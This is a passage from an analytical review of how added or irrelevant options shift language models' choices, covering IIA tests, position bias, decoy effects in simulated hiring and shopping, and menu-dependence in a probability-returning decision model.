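| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.327 | 5.1 times |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.322 | 5.2 times |
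| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.301 | 5.6 times |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.122 | 15 times |

Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' order of preference is fairly stable but its strength is not. The order can hold while the strength changes because most preferences are strong. For the seven models with public weights, the gap in log-odds between two portfolios averaged 4.2 when one offered more return at more risk. With a gap that size, a model picks its favourite 98.5 percent of the time. Cutting those odds by a factor of 15, the figure for Gemma 4, would still leave the favourite at 81 percent. But if a model chooses A over B 60 percent of the time, cutting the odds by a factor of 2.4, the equivalent figure for GPT-4o-mini, would lower that to 38 percent and make B the favourite.

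The same reasoning would reconcile GPT-4o-mini's IIA score of 0.586 with its 3 flips per 100 menus in the PrefGraph benchmark. The added option may well shift the odds often but change the favourite only when the two options were already close. The tasks are very different, though, and Buchanan and Foster do not report how often the useless portfolio changed the favourite, so the link is plausible but unmeasured.

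Order also matters most in near-ties. Buchanan and Foster swapped the order of the two portfolios and counted how often a model picked the same position both times, which meant that position had decided the answer. They tested each of the seven models with public weights on 180 pairs of each type.

| Type of menu | Choices decided by position, all seven models (percent) | Range across models (percent) |
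|---|---|---|
| One portfolio better on both return and risk | 0 | 0 |
| More return for more risk | 14 | 4–20 |
| Two portfolios of equal estimated value to the model | 42 | 27–59 |

These order effects matter in practice, although they are not menu-dependence. Buchanan and Foster's 14 percent figure comes from a row in which the two portfolios differ. It contradicts the claim in their main discussion that position bias appears only when the portfolios are identical and so has no economic consequences.

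They also suggest that position bias and menu-dependence go together, because models with very low reflexivity, such as Gemma 4, have some of the worst IIA scores. But the two scores correlate at only about 0.24 across all twelve models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has a reflexivity of zero and one of the best IIA scores, while Gemma 2 has a high reflexivity (0.797) and a poor IIA score (0.327).

The IIA failures persisted when Buchanan and Foster reworded the question in two other ways for the models with public weights. Gemma 4's index rose from 0.12 to between 0.26 and 0.28, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.92 to as low as 0.84. No model came close to a perfect score under any wording. These results cover only one narrow task and a model's initial response to it.

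### One ranking or several?

A model's choices can also conflict because it has more than one ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for this in seven open-weight models. They had the models compare pairs from four sets of 50 items: which of two US cities has more people, which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. Each model compared every pair many times, in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions.

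Every menu had exactly two options, so this experiment cannot detect a flip, but it can show whether one ranking plus noise describes the pairwise choices well. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favours sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Because these choices form a cycle, its most frequent answer to a menu of all three would contradict one of them.

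Chawla and colleagues tested for strong transitivity, the condition that single-utility models impose on pairwise choice frequencies. They measured how far the language models fell short of it and simulated the shortfall that chance alone would produce. The measured shortfall was larger than the simulated one for every model on every task, even with the wording and order held fixed. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points per triplet (Qwen 3.6 35B on cities) to 9 points (OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas). The simulation relies on an approximation that works best when the items have similar scores, so I wouldn't read much into the smallest excesses.

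They say this rules out any random utility model, but they simulated only the narrower single-utility model. The explanation that Chawla and colleagues prefer is itself a random utility model. In that explanation, the language model draws one of up to five lists of scores for each answer, with fixed probabilities, and then chooses from that list with some noise. Its choices can therefore contradict each other even though the lists and their probabilities stay the same.

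The researchers checked whether the extra lists were just fitting noise by hiding a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicting them from the rest. For most combinations of model and task, the version with several lists predicted the hidden pairs at least as well as the version with one. The gains were largest for the car dilemmas and half-lives.

Several lists do not explain everything, however. For 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit found only one list even though the choices had failed the single-utility test. The clearest example is OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, which had one of the largest excesses, at 7.7 points. Some of the high counts are also doubtful, because three of the fits came out between 4.4 and 4.9, and in simulated data the method recovered up to four lists reliably but did worse with five.

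A model with more than one ranking does not necessarily have more than one set of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B places Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its most common one, while Denver is actually the 19th largest US city. This looks like muddled knowledge. Chawla and colleagues likewise distinguish plural values in the moral task from confusion in the factual ones. They also acknowledge that noise correlated across items could produce the same pattern as several rankings.

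### Why other tests give different answers

Language models that grade other models' writing reverse their rankings more often than GPT-4o-mini did on the office tasks. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) asked two Llama 3 models to rank sets of three responses, A, B and C, to the same prompt. They then replaced C with a different response, D, and checked whether the order of A and B had reversed.

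| Judge | A and B listed first (percent reversed) | A and B listed last (percent reversed) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1 | 13.5 |

Replacing an option is better than adding one because both menus have three items and A and B keep their positions, so a shift in position cannot explain the reversals. Their position still matters a good deal, though, since reversals are more common when C or D comes before them.

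These rates may exceed 3 percent for reasons other than less stable judges. A full ranking exposes every reversal, including one between second and third place, whereas PrefGraph records only the winner of each menu and so can't show how the model orders the other two options. Tripathi and colleagues also give no reversal rate for the same menu shown twice, so some of the reversals may be chance variation.

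An older experiment found less consistent rankings, but its design makes the result hard to interpret. In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) had five models rank the four possible answers to each of 1,140 exam questions, then removed one answer and compared the new ranking with the old one. A score of 100 would mean that the remaining three answers stayed in the same order. Scores ranged from 66 for Llama 3 70B to 81 for GPT-4o when a random wrong answer was removed, and fell to between 50 and 66 when the right answer was removed.

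Zhao and colleagues conclude that removing the right answer significantly alters the models' preferences among the rest. But much of the fall may simply come from having only wrong answers left to rank. A model that knows the right answer will put it first both before and after a wrong answer is removed. Once the right answer is removed, there is often no good reason to prefer one of the three remaining answers to another, so their order could easily change even if the missing answer had no influence on it. Removing an answer also moves later ones up the list, and in a separate test these models changed between 17 and 33 percent of their pairwise choices when the two options swapped places.

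At the other extreme, GPT-3.5 was almost perfectly consistent in an experiment on budget choices. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes the 2023 experiment, in which Chen and colleagues gave the model money to divide between two goods at various prices. The choices concerned risk, time, sharing with others, and food. A budget is in effect a menu of every combination the model can afford, so changing the prices changes the menu. The model's average consistency score was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than the scores of human subjects in similar experiments.

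The score is the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how far every budget would have to shrink for the contradictions to disappear. A score of 0.997 corresponds to shrinking budgets by 0.3 percent. A contradiction between two bundles of nearly equal cost barely lowers the index, whereas a flip count gives a flip between two nearly equal actions the same weight as any other flip.

A model can also make consistent budget choices easily by following a rule of thumb. If it always spent half its money on each good, it would get a perfect score without having to compare the bundles, because that rule maximises an ordinary utility function. Andrews adds that the experiment used only two goods and relatively few budgets, and suggests that richer settings would be more demanding. He also reports a 2025 finding by Wen that giving a model a specialist role, such as economist or biotechnology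 expert, substantially reduced its consistency on this kind of test.

Much of the disagreement probably arises because tests differ in how many near-ties they contain and how heavily they count them. A model has little basis for ranking the wrong answers to an exam question, whereas in many office cases one action is clearly better. A flip rate therefore depends on the cases as much as on the model, and a rate measured on one set of cases does not carry over to another.

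### Models that reason before they answer

None of these experiments varied the menu for a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Buchanan and Foster tested only models that answer directly, and GPT-4o-mini and the Llama 3 judges are not reasoning models. PrefGraph came closest, with a prompt that asked for numbered reasoning. GPT-4o-mini passed in 43 of 50 combinations with that prompt and in 40 with the bare instruction, a difference too small to be much evidence that the request helped.

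Related tests give mixed evidence on whether reasoning makes models' choices more consistent. Andrews cites work by Tak and colleagues (2026) in which models that used more reasoning tokens complied substantially better with the axioms of expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk. One of those axioms, independence, concerns mixing two gambles with a third and is different from independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Chawla and colleagues tested several models that reason before choosing, including DeepSeek-R1 14B and OLMo 3 7B, and these models' pairwise choices still failed the single-utility test on all four tasks.

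Reasoning can also make order effects worse. When Buchanan and Foster asked four of their smaller models to explain their reasoning before choosing, the estimated position bias grew in all four. In Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 0.17 to 2.6 points of log-odds, and in Qwen 3 8B it also changed direction. They did not repeat the IIA test with reasoning, so we don't know whether reasoning first would have kept the third portfolio from shifting the odds.

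## Which added options move the choice, and which way?

In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, the third portfolio was worse than both of the others. Their index measures how far adding it moved the odds, but not which portfolio gained. Studies of human choice allow more specific predictions, based on how the added option compares with each of the original two.

Suppose a hospital is hiring a nurse and cares equally about experience in clinical decision-making and patient care. Applicant A has 3 years of decision-making and 6 of patient care, while applicant B has 6 and 3. The table shows how adding a third applicant, C, usually affects people's choices, according to the classic studies.

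| C's years of decision-making and patient care | How C compares with A and B | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | Worse than A at both, but better than B at patient care | Attraction: A gains share |
| 1 and 8 | More lopsided than A, which makes A the middle option | Compromise: A gains share |
| 6 and 3, give or take a month | Almost a copy of B | Similarity: C takes share mainly from B |

Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto documented the attraction effect in consumer research in 1982, and Itamar Simonson described the compromise effect in 1989. The similarity effect dates to Tversky's 1972 theory of elimination by aspects, in which whatever rules out B also rules out its near-copy C. B and C therefore split the choices B would have received alone, and A keeps its share.

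A fixed urn of rankings can produce the similarity effect, as in the earlier 45/35/20 example, but not an attraction effect that raises A's own share, because that would violate regularity. A weaker definition of the attraction effect requires only that A gain share relative to B. If the hospital was evenly split between A and B before the third option was added, a result of 48/40/12 would meet this definition, even though A's own share fell from 50% to 48% and a fixed urn could produce the same result.

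The compromise and similarity effects can also work in opposite directions. An applicant with 8 years of decision-making and 1 of patient care is more similar to B than to A, so the similarity effect should lower B's share of choices. But the same applicant makes B the middle option, so the compromise effect should raise it. Almost any shift can be attributed to some effect after the result is known, so a test is much more convincing if the tester predicts the direction beforehand.

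### How solid is the human evidence?

Researchers disagree about how easily the attraction effect replicates. According to *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024), Frederick and colleagues, and separately Yang and Lynn, reported failures to replicate it in 2014. Huber and his co-authors replied the same year that the effect appears consistently when experimenters keep the main features of the original design. That defence is reasonable, but it narrows the claim, since few real decisions are laid out like the original experiments.

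However, the effect has also appeared in choices about public policy, risk and delayed rewards, and in monkeys, frogs and amoeba-like organisms. Highhouse (1996) found it when people chose among three job candidates, and Slaughter and colleagues later found it when people judged candidates from video, without any numbers. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025) observe in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* that evidence from ordinary purchases is scarcer.

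Studies cited in *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) found that the compromise effect was stronger when people could not decline to choose, were under little time pressure or lacked information. A language model told to pick exactly one option also cannot decline.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as recruiters

The nurses in the example above come from Valkanova and Yordanov's experiment, the fullest early test of decoys on a language model. They told two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to act as a fair and experienced recruiter, stated that the two qualifications mattered equally, and asked for a single-letter answer. Each model first chose between A and B, then chose again with C added, who had 2 years of decision-making and 5 of patient care.

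They repeated this for six occupations: nurse, house cleaner, welder, full-stack developer, mechanical engineer and social psychologist. For the engineer and the psychologist, one of the two qualifications was a degree. In those two cases, A had a PhD and 3 years' experience, B had a bachelor's degree and 6 years, and C had a master's degree and 2 years.

Valkanova and Yordanov balanced the order by showing the three candidates in all six arrangements. They could read GPT-3.5's probabilities directly, but for GPT-4 they had to collect 100 answers per arrangement, or 600 per menu. They counted an attraction effect only if A's share of all choices rose, so every positive result also violates regularity.

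A's share rose in all six occupations for GPT-3.5 and in all but mechanical engineer for GPT-4. The average effect was larger for GPT-4, and its five increases were significant at the 1 percent level. With 600 answers per menu, a shift must reach about 7 percentage points to be significant at that level when the shares are near 50 percent.

The 600 answers are less informative than their number suggests, because GPT-4 often chose the same candidate nearly every time in any one arrangement, even though the experimenters had designed A and B to be equally good. With the nurses listed in the order C, B, A, it almost never chose A before C was added and almost always chose A afterwards. A complete reversal in one of the six arrangements moves the average by 17 percentage points. The significance test shows that the difference isn't sampling noise, but the evidence for each occupation rests on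 only six prompts, so the agreement across occupations is better evidence than any single p-value.

### Where the decoy has to stand

Valkanova and Yordanov then gave C every combination of experience (1 to 8 years) and degree (certificate to postdoc), and mapped which versions of C help A and which help B.

The map follows the human pattern closely. Candidates who were worse than A on both counts, but not worse than B, generally raised A's share. Candidates with the same relation to B raised B's share. A general preference for A or for patient care could not explain both effects. Candidates who were worse than both A and B made little difference.

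That last result does not necessarily conflict with Buchanan and Foster's finding that a portfolio worse than both others can shift the odds several-fold. They measured log-odds, often where the model strongly preferred one portfolio, and a shift of that size there would barely change the percentages on a map like this one.

The most effective position for a decoy depended on the kind of qualification. When both qualifications were years of experience, the effect was strongest if C was worse than A on both. When one was a degree, the effect was strongest if C had the same degree as A. This explains the exception among the engineers. GPT-4 showed no attraction effect when C had a master's degree, but A's share rose significantly when C had a PhD, as A did, but less experience. A tester who tried only the master's degree would have concluded that GPT-4 was unaffected in that occupation.

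GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect. A's share rose when C had 1 year of decision-making and 8 of patient care, which gave A the most balanced record of the three. A's share fell markedly when C was the balanced candidate. The rise is stronger evidence than the fall, because a balanced C is a strong candidate and would take share from someone even without a compromise effect. Both changes were smaller for GPT-3.5.

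### Candidates nobody can hire

A phantom decoy is an option that the chooser can see but cannot have. It can make people more likely to choose a similar, slightly worse option. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) calls this the aspiration effect. For example, a shopper who finds that the best laptop is out of stock may choose a similar but slightly worse laptop over a quite different one.

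Valkanova and Yordanov made phantoms by giving C better qualifications than A but no valid work permit, which the job required. Adding these candidates often made models more likely to choose A, though less consistently than adding inferior ones. So a model may respond to a candidate whom its instructions rule out, and telling it that it can't choose such candidates may not have the same effect as deleting them from the list before it sees them.

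C's gender also mattered, at least for GPT-3.5. Valkanova and Yordanov changed only a pronoun ("his" or "her") and gave A and B opposite genders. An inferior C helped A significantly more when the two had the same gender. But a male A almost always gained from C whatever C's gender, so their claim that C is effective only when the genders match is too strong. A female A did worse, and in two occupations a male C reduced her share.

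GPT-4 showed no significant gender difference on average. In three occupations, C's gender did not change the effect. In the other three, C was most helpful when A and C were both of the gender that dominates the occupation. With only six occupations, this pattern could easily be due to chance.

### Does instruction tuning strengthen the effect?

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then usually train it further to follow instructions, often using human ratings of its answers. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) asked whether this later training makes models more prone to human biases, including the attraction effect. They offered models frying pans, phones, cars and houses, each with a price and a quality rating, and presented the options in every order. They then measured the change in the share of choices going to the target, the product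 that the decoy should help. The target could be either the more expensive or the cheaper of the original two products.

| Model | Later training | Change when the target is dearer (points) | Change when the target is cheaper (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | none | −15 | −17 |
| DaVinci-002 | instructions | −13 | −8 |
| DaVinci-003 | instructions and human feedback | −2 | +8 |
| T5 | none | +2 | −15 |
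| Flan-T5 | instructions | −18 | +20 |
| Mistral 7B | none | +3 | −5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | instructions | +24 | −3 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the later training introduces or amplifies the biases they studied. The table only partly supports this for the decoy effect. Seven of the eight scores for the further-trained models are higher than the score of the model they started from, but only three are clearly above zero.

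Zero is also the wrong baseline for a weak model. A model that picks at random chooses the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three, so it scores −17 without having any preferences. A model that always picks the last option gets the same score, and Itzhak and colleagues report that DaVinci almost always did this. Training that raises such a model from −17 to zero may only have taught it to read the options and reject the decoy, so only a rise above zero is a sign of attraction.

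Flan-T5's −18 has a different cause. Without the decoy, the model chose the target, the more expensive product, almost every time, so the target's share could hardly rise. When an even more expensive decoy was added, the model sometimes chose the decoy instead, although its quality was no better.

Itzhak and colleagues also tested GPT-4, after showing it one unrelated example of the answer format. The target's share rose by 38 points when the target was the more expensive product and by 5 when it was the cheaper one. If GPT-4 already strongly favored the cheaper product, a cheaper target would have had little room to gain, which would explain the gap. GPT-4's earlier versions are not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the effect came from its later training.

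### Simulated shoppers

If models responded to decoys as people do, companies could use them to predict how customers will react to a product range. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested this with "digital twins", each a language model given a real person's answers to more than 500 questions and asked to respond to new questions as that person would.

In the part of the study on added options, 501 people and their twins each made three hypothetical purchases. One offered only two products, one included a decoy designed to produce the attraction effect, and one included an extreme option designed to produce the compromise effect. The products were printers, televisions and telephone plans, described by price and quality. The researchers wrote all the descriptions for the study, so they could not have been in the model's training data.

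| Effect on the target's share of choices | People | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction | Rose (p = 0.01) | No significant change (p = 0.10) |
| Compromise | No significant change (p = 0.38) | Fell (p < 0.001) |

The human attraction effect was modest, equivalent to an estimated rise from 50 percent to about 59 percent. The compromise effect appeared only among people who took longer to answer, which fits the earlier finding that time pressure weakens it.

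The twins did not reproduce the human pattern, but this is weaker evidence of stable choices than it looks, because they chose the target far more often than people did on every kind of menu. If a typical person chose the target half the time, the estimated gap implies that their twin would choose it about 94 percent of the time, which leaves little room for a decoy to increase that share.

The twins' apparent reversal of the compromise effect is also hard to interpret. Some twins may have preferred the extreme option, since it was not worse than the target in every way, as a decoy is. That would lower the target's share even if the odds between the original two products stayed the same. Likewise, if some of the people chose the extreme option and the target's share did not fall, the target must have gained relative to its original rival, which is the weaker form of the compromise effect.

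Another experiment by the same team, on whether people stick with a preselected option, gives a reason to prefer newly written products. The twins showed a strong effect in a famous organ donation scenario, copied word for word, but no significant effect in an altered scenario about green energy. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model's training data probably contained more about organ donation. A model might likewise reproduce the textbook answer to a familiar decoy problem, so tests that stay close to the original human experiments could overstate the decoy effect.

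### Towards the middle, or away from the extreme?

The actions in office tasks often run from mild to severe, though they rarely come with two numbers each. PrefGraph reports two patterns among GPT-4o-mini's flips on such tasks. In job screening, adding an extreme action ("auto-reject" or "fast-track") reportedly shifts the choice towards the middle, as in the compromise effect. In content moderation, where the actions range from approving a post to suspending the user, adding a lenient action shifts the choice towards stricter actions, and adding an extreme one shifts it towards moderate actions.

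In these two patterns, the added action shifts the choice in opposite directions. When "auto-reject" joined "hold" and "phone screen", the model switched from phone screen to hold, the action closer to the new one. When a lenient action joins two stricter ones in content moderation, the model reportedly moves away from it, to the strictest action. PrefGraph describes this as anchoring to the end of the range on the menu, but anchoring normally means a pull towards a reference point.

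If three actions were ordered by severity and every kind of flip were equally likely, two thirds of flips would match either the compromise effect or the moderation pattern by chance. In one third, the choice would move towards an added extreme and land on the middle action, as in the compromise effect. In another third, it would move away from an added extreme, as in the moderation pattern. In the remaining third, the added action would fall between the original two, so the flip would fit neither pattern.

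PrefGraph recorded 15 flips in job screening and 9 in content moderation, but does not state how many followed each pattern. These counts are too small and too coarse to show whether the patterns are due to chance. At least 9 of the 15 job-screening flips would have to land on the middle action to make chance an unlikely explanation (a probability of about 3 percent), and at least 6 of the 9 content-moderation flips would have to follow the pattern there. Both thresholds should be higher in practice, because several flips may involve the same case.

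PrefGraph breaks down only 8 of the 15 job-screening flips by instructions. Six occurred under the if-then rules and two under the bare instruction. Adding an action may also make its rule relevant, and the rule may affect the decision more than the action's place on the scale does. The worked example, the applicant with no computer science degree, also occurred under the if-then rules. It is a contradiction and has the form of a compromise effect, but one example can't show that GPT-4o-mini generally favors middle options.

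### Tests on newer models

Tests on models released after GPT-4 tend to be less direct. In *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, He and Liu (2025) tested eight biases on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3 models. They call six prevalent and name only the sunk cost and group attribution biases as having little impact, so the decoy effect is among the six. But some of their decoys may not have been true decoys. In one scenario the inferior phone costs $600, $850 or $1,000, while the phone it is meant to make more attractive costs $800 or $900. In half of the price combinations the "inferior" phone is cheaper, so a buyer could sensibly choose it.

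*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) describes a similar effect among simulated drivers who learn which road to take. Adding an inferior third road shifted traffic towards the road that was clearly better than it, even though hardly any drivers took the third road. Nobody had programmed that comparison into the simulation.

Much of the evidence on the most recent models concerns related questions. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) adds compromise and reframed options to two-choice moral dilemmas. The additions changed how often GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro acted on particular values, in some cases by more than 8 percentage points. But a model that picks a new option may act on a different value even if its choice between the original two would stay the same.

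*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026), the closest recent test, gives reason not to assume that reasoning helps models resist decoys. It plausibly could, since a model that compares the options step by step should notice that one of them is worse than another in every respect. The study had six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, shop in a simulated online grocery with reasoning either off or set to high. The shop sometimes preselected a product or displayed a cue about what other shoppers did, and the 3,600 simulated shoppers made 21,600 choices.

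With high reasoning, the models were less influenced by preselected products but more influenced by the social cue. The decrease was mostly in the larger models and the increase mostly in the smaller ones. Neither cue changes the menu, so the experiment doesn't test decoys, but it suggests that reasoning can strengthen some influences and weaken others. It could do either to the effect of a decoy. A decoy gives a model an easy argument for the target ("better than C on both counts"), but that argument has no bearing on whether the target is better than B. Halimeh and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which Bösch found the decoy effect in models that operate a graphical interface.

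### Do near-ties explain it?

Of the three effects, the attraction effect is the best supported in generative models. It appears in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 across most occupations, and in some of the models that Itzhak and colleagues tested. The evidence for the compromise effect is weaker. GPT-4 showed signs of it in hiring, but the digital twins' choices shifted in the opposite direction. None of these experiments isolates the similarity effect in a generative model, though Rajput and colleagues find it in Jev, the hosted decision model, where an added option takes share from the option it resembles.

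Much of the variation in these results comes from how close the two options were to a tie, because the same shift in the odds changes the shares most when the model chooses both about equally often. Valkanova and Yordanov gave A and B mirror-image qualifications and found effects almost everywhere. The digital twins started with a strong preference for the target and showed no attraction effect. Flan-T5 showed no attraction effect when the target was the more expensive product, which it already chose almost every time, but a clear one when the target was the cheaper product, whose share could still rise.

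In two models and across most occupations, adding an inferior version of either A or B made the models choose the original of that candidate more often. Near-ties do not explain this pattern, because if a model were nearly indifferent between A and B, an irrelevant third candidate would help each of them about equally often. Without a count of their directions, PrefGraph's flips could all be near-ties that tipped either way.

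The practical risk is therefore greatest where close rivals and inferior near-copies appear together. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that this can happen by accident in recruitment, when an applicant's old CV is still on file next to the current one. The old CV is a decoy because it is worse than the new one wherever the applicant has since gained experience, but still better than some rivals in some respects.

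## Are models built for choosing more stable?

The last two sections covered general-purpose models, which write text and can do many things besides choose from a list. A decision model only chooses, by reading a case, a question and a menu and returning a probability for each option instead of a written answer. Some developers train these models to choose well, so a company might reasonably expect the other options on the menu to affect their choices less.

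*SO-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for decision models, treats each decision as an input x = (s, q, C), where s is the information about the case, q is the question and C is a menu of K options. The model returns probabilities that satisfy

$$p(c_k \mid x) \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(c_k \mid x) = 1,$$

and it chooses the option with the highest one. The probabilities can come from a component trained to score options or from the internal scores of an ordinary language model. The menu C is part of the input x, so nothing in this definition stops the odds between two options from depending on the others.

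### What TypeSafe says about Jev

Most of the direct evidence concerns Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in early access in September 2026. Developers can ask Jev three main types of question, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026). Jev picks from named options for a Choice question, rates the case against a rubric for a Score question, and gives the probability that a statement is true for a Noul question. Menu-dependence is mainly an issue for Choice questions.

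Almeida (2026), TypeSafe's founder, writes in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that Jev's probabilities are calibrated and that the model "returns similar answers for similar inputs". Calibration means that answers given a probability of 80 percent are right about 80 percent of the time. TypeSafe trains for calibration with a method it calls Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, but has not published the full method or the model's architecture.

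A model can be well calibrated and still change its probabilities when the menu changes. Suppose Jev gives its answer a probability of 0.70 on each of 100 tickets with a short menu, and 70 of the answers are right. Adding an option that fits none of the tickets then raises half of the probabilities to 0.76 and lowers the other half to 0.64. If 76 percent of the answers in the first group and 64 percent in the second are right, the model is perfectly calibrated on both menus, even though the probability changed on every ticket.

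### Acting on the probabilities

The developer's own code determines how Jev's answer is used. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* lists "confidence-gated routing" and "intent routing" among the model's uses. *「判断に文章は不要」 Jevという確率を返すモデルへの回帰*, an article on the Japanese trade site @IT, gives a routing example in which a message to a company's enquiry desk could be a sales pitch or a request for training. Jev might return 0.62 for sales, 0.31 for training, 0.05 for a press enquiry and 0.02 for an existing customer.

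Thresholds then turn such numbers into actions. PromptQL's *How To Build a Jev Decision Workflow With No Engineering Help?* (2026), a guide from a vendor that integrates Jev, suggests acting automatically above 0.85, checking first between 0.6 and 0.85, and sending anything lower to a person. The thresholds apply to Jev's confidence value, which summarises how concentrated the probabilities are, so it changes when the probabilities shift.

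Other systems compare answers across cases. AI Engineer reports that the recruitment company Jack & Jill uses Jev to score 6,000 candidates for each open role and passes the top 2,000 to a second model. Menu-dependence doesn't affect such comparisons as long as every candidate is scored with the same question and the same possible answers. It can distort results when somebody changes the possible answers but keeps the old thresholds, or compares probabilities logged before and after the change. Both practices assume that an option's probability depends only on the case and the option itself.

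### Adding one option

Rajput and colleagues tested this assumption on Jev 1.13 in October 2026. Their paper is a preprint, but they pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses, cases, added options and analysis code before the first measurement. They made 299,463 calls to the model.

The cases came from three public datasets: 1,000 messages to a bank, 1,000 requests from a set with 150 possible intents, and 500 news stories as a control. For each case, the researchers paired the right label with the wrong label that Jev had rated highest in a preliminary run. If a customer asks where a new bank card is, for example, the two labels might be "card arrival" and "card delivery estimate". The researchers then compared Jev's answer when shown only these two labels with its answer after they added a third.

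The shifts come only from the 647 contested cases, about a quarter of the total, where both labels passed the 5 percent minimum. The table covers the two intent datasets. Positive numbers in its middle columns mean the odds moved towards the right answer.

| Added label | Typical size of shift in log-odds | Average shift, added label last | Average shift, added label first | Share taken by added label, bank messages (percent) |
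|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated subject | 0.20–0.23 | +0.05 | −0.01 | 0.1 |
| Random, same dataset | 0.20–0.21 | +0.03 | +0.05 | 0.1 |
| Similar to the right answer | 0.26–0.31 | +0.01 | +0.10 | 1.0 |
| Similar to the rival | 0.24–0.32 | +0.10 | +0.18 | 1.3 |
| Clone of the rival | 0.43–0.52 | +0.36 | +0.57 | 10.4 |

Every kind of label shifted the odds in both datasets by more than chance would explain. Even a news topic on a menu of banking intents typically moved the log-odds by 0.20, though it received almost none of the probability. Run-to-run noise was between 0.15 and 0.17 on the same scale, but the researchers had already removed it from the sizes in the table with their squared-excess correction, so the menu's effect is the full 0.20.

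A shift of 0.3, near the top of the range for labels other than the clone, changes a probability of 0.70 to 0.63 or 0.76, depending on its direction. In the enquiry-desk example, the same shift could lower the probability of "sales" from 0.62 to 0.56. A rule that sends cases below 0.6 to a person would then send this one, even though the message is the same and "sales" is still the top choice.

### Which option gains?

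A label similar to the rival lowered the rival's probability, as the similarity effect predicts. Rajput and colleagues reject the attraction effect, which would have raised it. However, they chose these labels only for their similarity, not for being inferior, and they leave the classic decoy design to future work. The result therefore does not conflict with GPT-4's choices among job candidates.

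The similarity effect does not fit all of the results either. A label similar to the right answer should take probability from it, but such a label made no detectable difference when it came last, and when it came first the odds moved towards the right answer by 0.10. Labels similar to the right answer and labels similar to its rival therefore both favoured the right answer when they came first, which neither effect predicts. The right answer and its rival are probably often similar to each other, so a label close to one may be close to both. This would blur the distinction between the two conditions, but it would not explain why both shifts favour the right answer.

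Shifts in individual cases are also typically much larger than the average shifts. For a label similar to the rival, the average shift of 0.10 accounts for about an eighth of the mean squared shift. The rest varies from case to case, so a deployer could not correct the odds by subtracting a fixed amount.

The clone produced a much more consistent shift. Across 547 contested cases, adding a paraphrase of the rival changed the average probabilities as follows:

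| | Right answer | Rival | Clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.656 | 0.344 | – |
| After, measured | 0.640 | 0.236 | 0.124 |
| After, predicted by Luce's rule | 0.488 | 0.256 | 0.256 |
| After, predicted by elimination by aspects | 0.656 | 0.172 | 0.172 |

When a clone of the rival was added, the right answer kept almost all of its probability, as elimination by aspects predicts. But the clone received only about a third of the combined probability of the rival and clone, instead of half. The log-odds of the right answer rose by 0.37 against the rival alone and fell by 0.11 against the rival and clone together. This is an intermediate result under the criteria set in advance.

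Poor paraphrases could explain the uneven split, but not the departure from Luce's rule. Under the rule, the ratio of the right answer to the rival should stay at 1.9 whatever score the clone gets, and the measured ratio rose to 2.7. The averages are compatible with regularity, since both original options lost share, but Rajput and colleagues did not test regularity case by case.

### How often did the top choice change?

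In the bank messages, the top choice changed in 5 to 6 percent of all cases when the added label was not a clone, and in 15 percent when it was. In contested cases, the rates were 14 to 16 percent without a clone and 31 percent with one.

Chance accounts for some of this. When the researchers repeated the menu of two unchanged, the top choice changed in 1 percent of all cases. But they showed the longer menu in two orders and counted a case as changed if either order gave a different top choice, so a chance change in either one was enough. Noise might therefore explain about 2 of the 5 to 6 percentage points.

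The paper gives no repeat rate for contested cases. But even if all the chance changes fell among the 319 contested bank messages, they would affect only about 3 percent of those messages, or 6 percent with two opportunities for a chance change. Chance would then account for less than half of the 14 to 16 percent.

Most changes after an unrelated or random label is added must be flips between the right answer and its rival, because the added label almost never had enough probability to win. With a clone, the top choice can also move from the rival to the clone, a paraphrase that scored higher than the rival's original wording in 25 percent of cases. The software would then record a different label even though the comparison with the right answer had not changed. The rates of 15 and 31 percent therefore overstate the number of flips.

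Adding a third label barely changed accuracy, which was 85.5 percent with two labels and between 85.3 and 86.1 percent with three, because about as many decisions changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Calibration barely changed either. A company that monitored only these two averages would probably not notice that the added label had changed individual decisions.

### Longer menus

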